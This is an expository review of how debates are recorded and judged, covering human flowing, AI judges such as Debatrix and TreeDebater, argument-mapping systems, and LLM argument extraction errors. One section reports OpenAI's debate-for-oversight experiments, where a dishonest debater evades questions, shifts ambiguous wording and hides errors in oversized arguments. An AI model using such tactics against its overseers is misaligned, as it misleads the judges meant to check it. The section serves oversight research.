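Abbreviations lose information too. Snider gives an example sentence saying that new mandatory minimum sentences would let criminals know they will do time if they get caught, and so make them think twice about committing more crimes. His shorthand for it is:

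```
↑ MM → percep of crims = ↓ Cr
```

Spelled out, this is roughly "more mandatory minimums change criminals' perceptions, which means less crime". It leaves out the condition "if they get caught", which matters because an opponent might well argue that criminals don't expect to be caught. Only a judge who remembers the speech can supply the condition, so the flow is a poor record for an outsider to check, especially when nobody has kept a transcript.

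Flowing also takes training. Corbit (2017), in a dissertation on how college debates are judged, reports that many scholars think the activity has come to exclude people outside the debate community. Snider warns debaters about judges who decide who should win and then sort out the issues to match, instead of reasoning from the flow to the verdict.

Nobody seems to have compared several judges' flows of the same round in a published study, the obvious way to find out how reliable flows are. *An examination of debater and judge perceptions in debate* (Weaver, 2011) looked at whether 380 debaters and 95 judges at seven college tournaments agreed about who had won. Agreement about the winner is a different measure, since debaters have a stake in the result, and a debater and a judge could agree with quite different notes.

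### AI judges that take notes

An AI judge can reread a transcript as often as it needs, so fast speech and mishearing are no longer a problem. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates full eight-speech policy debates. Its judge reads the complete transcript and writes a decision with reasons.

Three models judged the same 20 transcripts. Claude's verdicts agreed with Gemini's at a kappa of 0.75 and with GPT-4.1's at 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That would be good agreement, but the figures are a little odd, because GPT-4.1 reportedly chose the paper's system in 83% of debates, which would be 16.6 of the 20. The models may also agree because they share a bias.

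In *Debatrix*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) found such a bias when they tested whether an AI judge does better with notes. Debatrix gives a language model one speech at a time. The model analyses how the speech's arguments answer earlier ones, and the system stores the analysis. With each new speech, the model also receives the stored analyses, but not the earlier speeches. In other passes, the model analyses sources, language and how directly the speakers engage with each other. It then chooses a winner based on the combined analyses.

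One test used 22 debates from major tournaments in the British Parliamentary format, in which four teams give two speeches each. With these notes, an early version of ChatGPT named a winning team 51.5% of the time, compared with 34.9% for GPT-4, a stronger model that read each debate in one go. Of GPT-4's 66 verdicts over three runs, 56 went to the team that spoke last and none to either of the teams that spoke in the first half. Liang and colleagues suspect that the last speakers looked convincing because they could refute every other team without being refuted themselves. ChatGPT's choices with Debatrix were spread fairly evenly across the four teams.

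The notes removed an obvious bias, but they didn't make the judge reliable. Its score of 51.5% is weak for this test. Random guessing would score about 43%, because 16 of the 22 debates had two winning teams and the test counted either one as correct. The second team to speak won 16 of the debates, so a judge who always named it would score 73%.

It is also unclear how much the notes improved the model's reasoning. Liang and colleagues tried a version that reread the earlier speeches in full before analysing each new one. It completed only two-thirds of its judgements, because the text often exceeded the model's limit, but it was right in about 55% of those it completed. On these long debates, notes may have helped mainly by being short, which matters less now that models can read much longer texts. On 100 shorter online debates, where length was less of a problem, notes still gave a small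 advantage. Debatrix's error score was 41.8 with notes and 44.0 with the full speeches. Calling every debate a tie would have scored 48.2.

Researchers have since used Debatrix to score new debating systems, including in *R-Debater* (2025). But Debatrix's notes are written analyses and have no equivalent of an empty cell. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) comes closer to a flow. For every pair of challenge and rebuttal, an AI adjudicator decides whether the challenge stands, the rebuttal stands, or the matter is unresolved. It scores each by a logical and a normative standard that the researchers can vary. In the bus debate, it could rule that A's answer on cost succeeds but that one winter's trial leaves the question about batteries unresolved. The adjudicator offers no arguments of its own and doesn't see the character assigned to each debater.

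A simpler approach is to put the rules of flowing into the judge's instructions. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) prompts an AI judge to track how the arguments develop within each clash, address every dropped argument and introduce none of its own. But instructions don't guarantee that the judge follows each argument correctly. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) notes that most research on debates between language models still evaluates only the outcome. A judge can reach a correct verdict from bad notes, so it is hard to tell from this research how good an AI judge's record is.

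### TreeDebater's flow tree

*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest automated equivalent of a human flow. Its system, TreeDebater, uses this record to plan its own speeches, not to judge the debate. Before the debate, it prepares possible attacks and answers in a "rehearsal tree". During the debate, it keeps one flow tree for each side's claims.

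Each node in a flow tree holds a claim, the arguments for it, a status of "proposed" or "attacked", and a count of how often speakers have come back to it. After every speech, the system turns the arguments into entries that each specify an action, a claim, an argument and a target. It then updates the tree:

| Action | Update |
|---|---|
| Propose | Add a new node under the root and mark it "proposed" |
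| Reinforce | Find the target, add one to its count, and add the new argument to it |
| Attack or rebut | Find the target, add one to its count, and mark it "attacked"; add the reply beneath it as a new node marked "proposed" |

The system finds the target by converting claims into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looking for the most similar node with a similarity above a fixed threshold. Placing A2 under B2 therefore takes the same inference that an extractor has to make, and an error would put the answer in the wrong place or leave it out.

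If everything goes well, the bus debate ends with A1 and A2 marked "proposed" and the other three arguments marked "attacked", including A0, which is accepted under grounded semantics. The update rule never changes a claim back after its attackers have been answered. This is reasonable for a debater, who uses the tree to help choose the next move. B can see that A1 and A2 still need answers, and the counts show which points have had the most attention. A judge would need a further rule to reach a verdict from the tree.

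Wang and colleagues compared TreeDebater with Agent4Debate, an earlier system in which several AI agents research, write and review speeches together. They ran both systems on Gemini 2.0 Flash and then on DeepSeek-V3, and recruited listeners online. In the comparison by stage, both systems wrote the next speech for the same unfinished debate. Listeners heard the two versions in random order, scored each from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, and chose the better one. In the comparison by debate, the two systems debated each other for 20 minutes. Three listeners voted before and after each debate, and a system won a vote if the listener moved towards its side. The systems then swapped sides and debated the motion again.

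| Model | By stage: TreeDebater / baseline | By debate: TreeDebater / baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% / 28% (reported as 1.5 times) | 46% / 13% (3.5 times) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% / 20% (2.5 times) | 40% / 30% (1.3 times) |

(The remaining cases were ties.)

The ratio of 3.5 comes from only four motions. With DeepSeek, the advantage was much smaller across seven motions, and listeners rated the baseline's rebuttals and closing speeches slightly more persuasive on average.

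Besides the flow tree, the systems also differed in how they handled the time limit. TreeDebater revised its speeches to fit, and always succeeded. The baseline's closing speeches met the limit only 13.5% of the time with Gemini and 5.8% with DeepSeek, and the researchers cut off whatever ran over. Listeners may therefore have preferred TreeDebater partly because its speeches weren't cut off. Wang and colleagues also tested TreeDebater without the flow tree and found that it used a narrower range of moves in its rebuttals, but they didn't report whether listeners found it less persuasive.

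## Debaters declare the structure: typed claims with prose attached

A policy debater can announce which argument she is answering, but the judge still decides where to write the answer. Debaters can instead record the connection themselves by posting nodes. Each node has a type, a target (the node it answers), a one-line claim, and a prose body of any length.

Speaker A's point about fuel savings might look like this, with some invented figures:

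```
Node:    A2
Author:  Speaker A
Type:    objection
Target:  B2 (electric buses cost twice as much)
Claim:   Fuel savings repay the extra purchase price in six years.
Body:    An electric bus costs $600,000 and a diesel one $300,000. On
         our routes, electricity costs about $50,000 a year less than
         diesel, so a bus recovers the extra $300,000 in six years.
         The city usually keeps its buses for twelve. These figures
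         leave out the chargers that the depot will need.
```

With the original sentence, an extractor had to work out what "the difference" meant, pick a target from the four other units, and choose between attack and support. Speaker A has now settled all three, so a program can draw the arrow from A2 to B2 by copying two fields, without interpreting any prose.

The fields settle only what A meant to do, and the program would copy a wrong target just as readily.

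### Issues, positions and arguments

The idea dates back to at least 1970, when Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems (IBIS) to help groups plan and settle political questions. Their abstract, hosted by the CogNexus Institute, lists the elements as topics, issues, questions of fact, positions, arguments and model problems. Government agencies were already testing three manually operated versions.

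*Issue-Based Information Systems for Design* (1988) describes the core of the IBIS method. Each issue has several alternative positions, and arguments support or object to a position or to another argument. New issues that arise are handled the same way. In IBIS, the bus debate would begin a step earlier, with an issue such as "What kind of buses should the city buy?" A0 would be one position, and somebody could add trolleybuses as another. B1 and B2 would object to A0, and A1 and A2 would object to them.

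gIBIS, a graphical software version from the late 1980s, drew the nodes and links as a network on the screen and kept the text of each node in a separate window. Several people could add to the same network. *From gIBIS to MEMETIC* (2006) describes a later program, Compendium, which has extra node types for notes, references and decisions, as well as lists and maps that hold other nodes. Users presumably needed somewhere to put material that wasn't an issue, a position or an argument.

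*Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1991) is more critical, and draws on its researchers' experience of building such systems. One of its complaints is that IBIS can't show that one issue depends on another. The question of where to put the chargers arises only if the city buys electric buses, but IBIS would record both issues without linking them. The paper also argues that recording arguments doesn't help designers by itself, and that people have to work to make the record useful.

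### What happened when large groups tried it

Much of the evidence on typed nodes comes from the Deliberatorium, a web system Mark Klein developed at MIT. *The MIT Collaboratorium* (Klein, 2007) describes it under an earlier name. Klein reports that thousands of people have since used it, at organisations including Intel and the Italian Democratic Party.

*The Medium is the Message* (Klein, 2025) lists the Deliberatorium's current types as questions, answers, criteria for a good answer, arguments and ratings. Arguments can support or rebut an answer or another argument. Klein explains the working rules in *deliberatorium hack*, an entry in a contest for management ideas, on the Management Innovation eXchange. The screen shows one line per post on the left, and the full text opens on the right, where people can edit, discuss and rate it.

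Authors must first "unbundle" what they want to say into separate issues, ideas and arguments. Only moderators can see a new post until they have checked that it follows the format. After that, any user may edit it, though under the rules, anyone who disagrees should post a counterargument instead of weakening the original. The software keeps old versions so users can undo damaging edits.

In the first large test, 220 master's students at the University of Naples spent three weeks discussing what use Italy should make of biofuels. They wrote nearly 2,000 posts, and subject experts judged the resulting map remarkably comprehensive. The students structured about two-thirds of their posts correctly at first and about 85% by the end. Most mistakes were easy to fix. A typical one was labeling an argument for an idea as an "idea".

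The students therefore learned the format fairly quickly, but they were engineers and had help from two part-time moderators. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Way to Collaborate*, the moderators rejected off-topic posts and helped decide where each post belonged in the map, so the figures don't show how often authors would choose the right target without help.

Klein later ran a randomised trial without moderators. More than 400 people used the Deliberatorium to discuss eight newspaper articles, and a similar group used an ordinary forum with threaded replies. Klein expected less abuse in the map, because every point on a question appears in one place and nobody has to be outrageous to get noticed. Google's Perspective tool scored each post for toxicity from 0 to 1:

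| System | Posts | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 915 | 0.19 |
| Deliberatorium | 812 | 0.14 |

Posts scoring above 0.3 were about twice as common in the forum. Klein admits that the tool is imperfect and cites a sarcastic remark that it scored as almost harmless. People may also just write more formally when filling in a field marked "argument". The trial didn't measure how well people reasoned, which is separate from how civil they were.

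In *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms*, Spada, Klein and colleagues report a pilot experiment comparing the Deliberatorium with a forum. They found that the two designs encouraged different levels of argumentation, with no significant change in how active people were or how many stayed.

### Kialo and Argdown

The debate website Kialo has a simpler scheme. Every claim below the main thesis is a pro or a con of the claim above it. Claims are short, and users can add sources and discuss a claim in comments, so most of the prose is outside the claims.

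For *Managing conflict in online debate communities* (2019), Beck, Neupane and Carroll took part in the site for ten months to study how people run it. Writers submit claims, and teams of moderators accept or reject them, then edit and rearrange the debate as it grows. An accepted claim may therefore lose the wording or position its author chose. The moderators also hold views on the topics, which Beck and colleagues identify as a common source of conflict between them.

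Argdown is a way of writing an argument map as plain text. The author puts the title of a statement in square brackets and the title of an argument in angle brackets, and writes the prose after the colon. A minus sign marks an attack on the entry above, and a plus sign marks support. Half of the bus debate would look like this:

```
[Electric buses]: The city should buy electric buses.
  - <Cost>: Electric buses cost twice as much.
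    - <Fuel savings>: Fuel savings repay the extra
      purchase price in six years.
```

Software can turn the indented text into a diagram. Indentation replaces the target field, so the author declares a link by choosing where to type. Anyone who has the file can edit it, and a group that shares one has to agree on its own rules.

### Cards and their tags

Policy debaters already use something close to a typed node, a piece of evidence they call a card. The debater writes a short tag that sums up the point. In the speech, the debater reads the tag, then the source's author and date, then a passage from the source. The passage may run from a few sentences to more than two pages, so debaters highlight the words they plan to read aloud.

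In A2, Speaker A wrote both the one-line claim and the prose body. With a card, the debater writes only the tag, and has every reason to make the quotation sound as strong as possible. Suppose B supports the point about winter with this card:

> **Tag:** Batteries fail in winter.
>
> **Quotation:** "On the coldest days, some older **buses lost** up to **a third of their range**, and operators shortened two routes."

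The tag replaces some older buses with batteries in general, the coldest days with winter, and a loss of range with failure. The highlighting (in bold) distorts the source further. Read aloud, it becomes "buses lost a third of their range", which leaves out "some older", "up to" and the weather. Those words all come from the source, but its author would probably object to how they are used.

A judge flowing at speed will write down the tag, or a few words of it. The other team can ask to see the card and point out what the tag left out. Judges often ask to read disputed cards after the round, but some tournaments ban this, and some judges refuse because they think the debaters should have done that work. If nobody checks the card, B gets credit for an argument that the evidence doesn't support.

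### Splitting an argument into short claims

AI safety researchers turned to declared structure after trouble with free text. *Writeup* (2020) describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in late 2019, with people standing in for AI systems. The debaters argued about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

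In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater often ignored questions or pretended not to understand them, and judges lost track of which objections had received an answer. Even smart judges who spent about an hour on a debate weren't reliable. Barnes and colleagues therefore tried a stricter format:

1. Both debaters support their positions at the same time, with two to four claims each. The whole argument, including the position, must fit into 250 characters.
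2. Each debater raises objections to the other's claims, or to the way they fit together, in another 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Its winner wins the whole debate.

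In the bus debate, A might claim that fuel savings repay the extra cost in six years and that the city keeps its buses for twelve. B might object that the calculation leaves out the chargers. If A challenges this, the next round could be entirely about the chargers, with no discussion of the winter trial.

The researchers hadn't settled who should choose the objection for the next round. To be cautious, they let the dishonest debater choose, so the honest one had to be ready to win on any objection.

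The format made evasion harder, but 250 characters left no room for a prose body, and the short claims were often ambiguous. Suppose A argues that savings repay "the extra cost" in six years, so the switch will save the city money. If "the extra cost" means only the higher price of the buses, the six-year figure may be right, but it doesn't show that the city will save money after paying for chargers. If the phrase includes the chargers, the conclusion follows, but six years is too short. A can use the narrow meaning when B attacks the figure and switch to the broad one when B attacks the conclusion.

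Barnes and colleagues' remedy was to let B cross-examine a copy of A from the moment when A wrote the claim, before A knew which part B would attack. The copy has to say whether "the extra cost" includes the chargers, and B can quote the answer to the judge. Developers can copy an AI system this way. For human debaters, the researchers suggested teams of two, in which one partner leaves the room and later answers having seen only the earlier part of the debate.

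They describe the method as promising in several practical cases, but that is far from showing that judges met the 90% target. They also identified a problem the method didn't solve. A dishonest debater could present an argument so large that the opponent knew it contained an error but couldn't find it. Declaring the parts of an argument doesn't help much when the opponent can't tell which part to attack.

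### A human position under pressure from a language model

In *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026), a person develops a position instead of judging a debate. A language model looks for problems with the position, and the person decides which are real. There is no winner. The aim is to turn what an expert knows into a formal record of which statements follow from which.

The expert's position is written [C : D], where C lists the expert's commitments and D lists the statements the expert denies. The model proposes tensions, each a claim that nobody could coherently hold a particular set of these commitments and denials. The expert can retract a commitment or denial in the set, refine one to remove the conflict, or contest the tension. The system records the inference behind the tension as accepted if the expert retracts or refines, and records no inference if the expert contests it.

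For example, Speaker A might commit to three claims: electric buses repay their extra price before the city replaces them, repayment takes six years, and the city replaces its buses after five. The model should detect that these can't all be true. A might then withdraw the first claim or correct "five" to "twelve".

The system stores each commitment, denial, tension and challenge as a labelled entry on GitHub, where people can comment on it. The model does the labelling and record-keeping, which saves the author much of the work, but the author still makes the final decision about which inferences count.

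Allen tested Elenchus on a 350-word passage from PROV-O, a web standard for recording where data came from, with one of the standard's editors as the expert. The model extracted ten commitments from the passage and raised seven challenges to points the passage left unclear. The expert replied with new commitments and retracted one, which left 19 commitments, no denials and nine accepted inferences. Six of the seven challenges matched design problems that the standard's working group had documented.

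The model's questions were sensible, at least for a short text about a well-known standard. But the expert already knew the answers, and Allen presents the case as an illustration, not an evaluation. The expert can quickly reject a false alarm, but a tension the model misses is harder to deal with because nothing alerts the expert to it.

Allen also ran an automated reasoner on the record and found that its inferences had properties that match the standard's design. For example, adding a premise could make an inference fail. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the record contains only the inferences that the expert accepted, apart from the trivial rule that nobody can assert and deny the same statement. An inference with an extra premise fails because nobody recorded that combination, whether or not the extra premise makes any difference.

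### What authors know, and what the labels cost them

The best argument for declared structure is that the author knows what she meant, while an extractor or a judge has to infer it. The declaration is also public during the debate, so if A files an answer under the wrong objection, B can complain at once and A can move it.

Authors can know what they meant and still choose the wrong label, as happened in a third of the early posts in Naples. Polberg and Hunter's readers likewise found it easier to notice that two statements were related than to name the relation. Authors can probably identify the point they are answering more reliably than the type of answer they are giving. A format could take advantage of this by asking them to name the target and choose from only two or three types.

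The format also takes effort, because an author has to read enough of the map to find the right spot for a post, and this gets harder as the map grows. Cristiano Ferri Faria, who worked on a similar project for Brazil's House of Representatives, raised this point in a comment on Klein's contest entry. He added that some people only want to tell their own story, and may feel that an argument map has no place for it. Another commenter asked whether software could suggest where to put a post. Klein replied that he had tried this but switched it off because it wasn't accurate enough. He now thinks software can do most of the work of spotting duplicates.

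Spada and colleagues found that activity didn't fall significantly, which is somewhat reassuring, but their participants had already agreed to take part. Outside experiments, argument-mapping tools have not spread widely, mainly because they are hard to use.

Debaters may also have to label a point before they know what kind of point it is. Suppose B reads A2 and wonders whether the figures include maintenance. This might turn out to be an objection, a request for information or nothing at all, and B won't know until A answers. If the form offers only "support" and "objection", B has to choose one before finding out. Compendium's notes and the Deliberatorium's questions both let people contribute before they have made up their minds.

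Perhaps the most serious drawback is that important reasoning can sit in the prose body, where the graph doesn't show it. A2 depends on the city keeping its buses for more than six years, but this assumption has no node of its own, so B can dispute it only by attacking A2 as a whole. Someone looking at the graph then can't tell whether B is disputing the fuel prices, the age of the buses or the arithmetic. The Deliberatorium's rule that authors must unbundle their posts would turn the assumption into a separate argument. But authors often don't notice an assumption until someone questions it, and unbundling everything would make the main points hard to find among dozens of trivial ones.

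*Enacting Social Argumentative Machines in Semantic Wikipedia* (Groza and Indrie, 2013) describes ArgNet, a system that scores arguments without using their text. Its form is very like the one for A2, with fields for a short summary, text of any length, a link to a source and the author's degree of certainty. ArgNet calculates each node's credibility as a weighted sum of inputs that include the stated certainty, how often other arguments use the node, its weakest support and the number of attacks on it. An argument with an empty text field could therefore score as high as one with a careful proof. When a user asks for an explanation of a result, ArgNet joins the summaries along the most credible path, again leaving out the text.

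### When the label and the body disagree

If the one-line claim in A2 read "Electric buses are cheaper overall", the same body would leave out the chargers and so wouldn't establish the claim.

There is a good case for holding A to the line, because everyone reads it, B had to decide whether to answer it, and A chose the wording. If the body always took priority, A could post a bold claim, get credit from people who read no further, and retreat to the careful version in the body when challenged. Barnes and colleagues' dishonest debaters used ambiguous phrases in the same way.

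But the reasons are in the body, and a single line can't state every condition. Treating the line as final would also penalise honest mistakes like those in Naples, where students labelled an argument for an idea as an idea.

A sensible compromise is to credit the debater only for what both the line and the body support. A's claim would then shrink to "cheaper before counting the chargers". The same rule covers a body that goes further than its line. If A had ended A2 with a sentence about asthma, B might reasonably have skipped it because the line was about cost, so A should have to post it as a separate node. For a card, the evidence proves no more than the quotation supports, because a debater can't make a source stronger by summarising it. The debater may still argue for the tag, but without the source's authority.

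Mistakes in the type or target need different treatment, since an arrow has no weaker version to fall back on. If the body of A2 plainly answers B2 but A has filed it under B1, A should be able to move it while B still has a turn to reply. After that, moving it would have the same effect as making a new argument in the last speech. Deliberate misfiling would call for a stricter rule, but it can be hard to tell from a mistake.

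Under any of these rules, somebody has to read the attached prose, at least where the debaters disagree about a label. Declaring the structure means that no extractor has to interpret every sentence, but somebody still has to interpret the disputed nodes, which often decide the debate.

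## Where extraction errors enter and when they change the verdict

Some extraction errors reverse the verdict and others don't affect it. If an extractor omits A1, the result of the winter trial, B1 appears unanswered and the grounded calculation rejects A0. If it omits B1, A0 faces one fewer objection and still wins. In a graph like this one, where each argument attacks only one other and there are no loops, omitting an objection to A0 can only help A0, and omitting an answer to an objection can only hurt it.

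The share of arguments that an extractor recovers is a poor guide to whether its verdict is correct. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which speakers make six arguments about two proposals. One summary keeps four of the arguments but omits both attacks on one proposal, so that proposal seems to have net support when it faced net opposition. Another summary keeps only three arguments but gets both proposals right.

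### One mistake at a time

This is what single mistakes do to the bus debate if the extractor gets everything else right:

| Mistake | Grounded verdict on A0 |
|---|---|
| Joins B's two objections into one unit | Accepted, even if A never answers the point about cost |
| Joins A's two answers into one unit, which may attack only B1 | Rejected |
| Loses B1 | Accepted |
| Loses A1 | Rejected |
| Doesn't link A2 to B2 | Rejected |
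| Records A2 as support for B2 | Rejected |
| Reverses the arrow between A1 and B1 | Rejected |

Joining B's objections into one unit is an easy error to overlook because the verdict happens to be right. But one answer now defeats both objections, so A could ignore the objection about cost and still win. Joining A's answers causes trouble even when the extractor lets the combined unit attack both B1 and B2. If B later shows that the winter trial was badly run, that defeats the whole unit, including the point about fuel savings.

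Invented units can also change the result. If a speaker mentions a view to reject it and the extractor records it as the speaker's own, the extractor has added an argument that nobody made. If that argument attacks A0 and has no answer, A0 is defeated.

An invented argument can change which other arguments are accepted without being accepted itself. In *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man*, Kampik and Nieves (2019) start with an argument *a* that attacks *b*, so *a* is accepted. They then add an argument *c*, which attacks *a* and is attacked by *b*. The three attacks now form a cycle, and none of the arguments is accepted under grounded semantics. Suppose an extractor similarly turns a stray remark into an argument C, with an arrow from B1 to C and another from C to A1. A1 can no longer defeat B1, so A0 is no longer accepted.

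Kampik and Nieves prove that, for many ways of reading an attack graph, this can't happen if additions create no loops and no attacks that start from a loop. An easy way to avoid loops is to let arrows run only from later statements to earlier ones, as Cunningham and colleagues do for arguments from speeches. This rule also prevents the reversed arrow in the table, since A1 comes after B1.

The rule does penalize a speaker who answers an objection in advance. If A had opened by mentioning the winter trial and B had then said that batteries fail in winter (B1), the rule would allow only an arrow from B1 to A's answer. B1 would have no attacker, so A would lose.

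### Finding which units belong together

Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, measured errors at each stage on three collections of dialogue: QT30, the *Question Time* collection; US2016reddit, Reddit users' reactions to the 2016 US presidential debates; and RIP1, conversations from a collaborative mystery game. They used part of QT30 to train two systems built on older neural networks. They also prompted three language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, using up to five worked examples.

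A unit counted as correct if it overlapped a human-marked unit by at least half. A link counted as correct only if both of its units matched, the annotators had linked the same pair, and the label was right. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, which produced the whole graph in one step after seeing five examples. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the human answers that it finds.

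| Collection | Units: precision / recall | Links: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| QT30 | 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.44 / 0.22 |
| US2016reddit | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.41 / 0.17 |
| RIP1 | 0.34 / 0.43 | 0.27 / 0.08 |

The best recall for links on QT30, from a DeepSeek model, was only slightly higher at 0.24. The trained two-step system had a precision of 0.12 and a recall of 0.06.

Most of the errors came from pairing statements. On QT30, Qwen missed 763 links and mislabelled only 18. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that telling support from attack is fairly easy once a model has found the right pair. That seems right, but about six in seven of the human-annotated links were supports, and the pairs the model found were probably the clearest ones.

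Unit errors also led to link errors. Across the model's graph and the human one, 921 links had an end with no counterpart in the other graph. The precision figure seems to leave these out, so the share of correct links in the raw graph is probably below 44%.

Some of the low recall comes from the prompt, which limited links to those the text clearly signals, with words such as "because", "but" or "however", and excluded doubtful ones. None of the replies in the bus debate contains such a word. A model that followed the prompt strictly could return five arguments and no links, and A0 would win because nothing attacked it. With a less strict prompt, models would find more of the real links but presumably also add more false ones.

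The models also tended to link units to their immediate neighbours. This did less harm on QT30, where few links join units three or more sentences apart, than on the other two collections, where about a quarter do. In the bus debate, B1 is the only argument that directly follows the one it attacks. An extractor that found only this link would treat B1 as an unanswered objection and reject A0.

### Longer debates and unfamiliar material

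Supplying the units makes the task easier, but models still tend to do worse when there are more arguments. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* tested how well four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, could reconstruct the graph from a list of arguments. On short debates from DebatePedia, with 13 arguments on average, their average F1 was 0.71 after three worked examples, but only 0.31 without any. On *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury's deliberations, the best average was 0.59. The same prompt scored 0.71 on the last act, which has 11 arguments, and 0.56 on the first, which has 39.

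Another test suggests that the models got much of the structure from the order of speaking. The researchers shuffled the arguments in ways that left the graph unchanged, asked Llama 3 70B to rank them by strength, and compared its rankings with ones computed from the graph. With three worked examples, shuffling lowered the correlation between the rankings (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. Speaking order is less helpful in debates where both sides write at once.

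Older systems had similar trouble with chains of reasoning. The program in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016) recovered only 34.7% of the 98 arguments in which one premise supported another, and it tended to produce graphs that were too shallow. The bus debate consists of two such chains, with attacks in place of supports, and the verdict depends on the links furthest from A0.

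An early version of Stab and Gurevych's program left 37.1% of premises without any link. They fixed this by adding a step that chooses the best tree for each paragraph, in which every premise must have exactly one target. The F1 for linked pairs rose from 0.51 to 0.59. However, a premise gets a target even when the program can't identify the real one, so some missing links become wrong links. When Stab and Gurevych artificially corrected parts of the output, they found that link errors harmed the claim and premise labels more than label errors harmed the links, and they recommended working on links first.

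A system's score on one collection may not predict its score on another. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) tested this by having four programs, of a kind older than today's large language models, tell arguments from other sentences in 17 English collections. When the programs were trained and tested on the same collection, their best scores averaged a macro F1 of 0.79. When they were trained on one collection and tested on another, 97% of the scores were below that average and 62% were below 0.65.

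Feger and colleagues then removed punctuation and about half the words in each sentence, including "the", "against" and "because". Three of the four programs did almost as well as before. They had apparently learned which subjects come up in arguments more than how people argue. The programs also missed real arguments more often than they mislabelled other sentences as arguments, so a program like this might well discard A's sentence about the winter trial. Training on many collections together helped somewhat.

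### Newer models and the human ceiling

Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. More recent results are better, but they come from easier tasks. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* tested GPT-5.2 on whether a text argues for or against a given thesis. The model was right 91.9% of the time on one collection and 78.0% on another, where it could also answer that the text was not an argument. Both tests supplied the thesis, so the model didn't have to work out which of many earlier statements a reply was about.

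Cunningham and colleagues tested a task closer to the real one. They showed models pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates and asked whether one supported the other, attacked it or did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given no examples, agreed with human experts 74% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (76.6%).

That is encouraging, but those 481 pairs were a selected sample. The longest debate the team analysed has 198 arguments, which gives 19,503 pairs even if arguments can answer only earlier ones. Wrongly linking 5% of those pairs would add about 975 arrows. To save money, the team built its graphs with Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 68%. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

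Disagreement between annotators limits how high these scores can go. Three annotators labeled 80 of the student essays for Stab and Gurevych. When one of them marked an attack, another marked the same attack 59% of the time, saw no link 31% of the time, and called it a support the rest of the time. Human annotators scored an F1 of 0.76 for linked pairs and 0.70 for attacks, while the program scored 0.59 and 0.41.

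A program that scored above this ceiling might only have learned one annotator's habits. Human disagreement can also change the verdict, because two careful people can draw different graphs of the same debate and get different winners.

### What missed links do to the verdict

The bus debate shows how much recall matters. Suppose an extractor finds all five arguments and invents no links, but finds each of the four real links with probability *r*, independently of the others. B1 defeats A0 only if the extractor finds the arrow from B1 to A0 and misses the one from A1 to B1. This has probability *r*(1 − *r*), and the same goes for B2. The grounded calculation therefore accepts A0, correctly, with probability

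```
(1 − r(1 − r))²
```

Now take A2 out of the debate, so that A never answers the objection about cost and A0 should fall. A0 survives only if the extractor misses the arrow from B2 to A0 and B1 does no harm. The calculation correctly rejects A0 with probability

```
1 − (1 − r)(1 − r(1 − r))
```

| Chance of finding each link | Correctly accepts A0 when A answers both objections | Correctly rejects A0 when A ignores cost |
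|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

The last row uses Qwen's recall on QT30, which is 0.22. At that recall, A0 is accepted 69% of the time if A answers the point about cost and 65% of the time if A doesn't, so A's answer hardly affects the verdict. In general, answering raises A0's chance of acceptance by *r*²(1 − *r* + *r*²), which is 0.74 when *r* is 0.9 but only 0.04 when *r* is 0.22.

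Missing most of the links therefore favours A, because A0 stands unless something attacks it. If the record had started from the claim that the city should keep its diesel buses, the same errors would have favoured B.

This also explains why the middle column rises again at the bottom. An extractor that found no links would accept A0 every time, so it would score perfectly on a test made up of debates the proposal deserved to win. A fair test needs plenty of debates in which the claim that stands by default should lose.

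The advantage shrinks as the number of objections grows. When *r* is 0.22, an unanswered objection defeats A0 with probability 0.22, and an answered one still does so with probability 0.17. A proposal that has answered ten objections survives only 15% of the time. In a long debate, the verdict depends mainly on how many objections B raises, whether or not A answers them. Even with good recall, when *r* is 0.9, a proposal that has answered ten objections survives only 39% of the time.

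Graphs drawn by people have the same problem. If one person's graph counts as the truth and another person draws the links, putting the annotators' 59% into the formulas gives 0.57 and 0.69.

Real errors won't be independent. An extractor that favours links between neighbouring sentences will repeatedly miss the same kind of link, and one that can't work out what "the difference" refers to may miss several links that depend on it. Invented links can also change the verdict. A false attack on A0 from an accepted argument defeats it however well A has answered B, while a false attack on one of B's objections can save A0 when it should lose. The figures show which way missed links shift the result, but they don't predict the error rate of any particular system.

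### Tracing the graph back to the transcript

One remedy is to have the extractor copy the text of each unit word for word, as Bhargava and colleagues told their models to do. A program can then check that the words occur in the transcript, which catches made-up units. It can also highlight the passages that belong to no unit, so that a reader can check them for answers the extractor missed.

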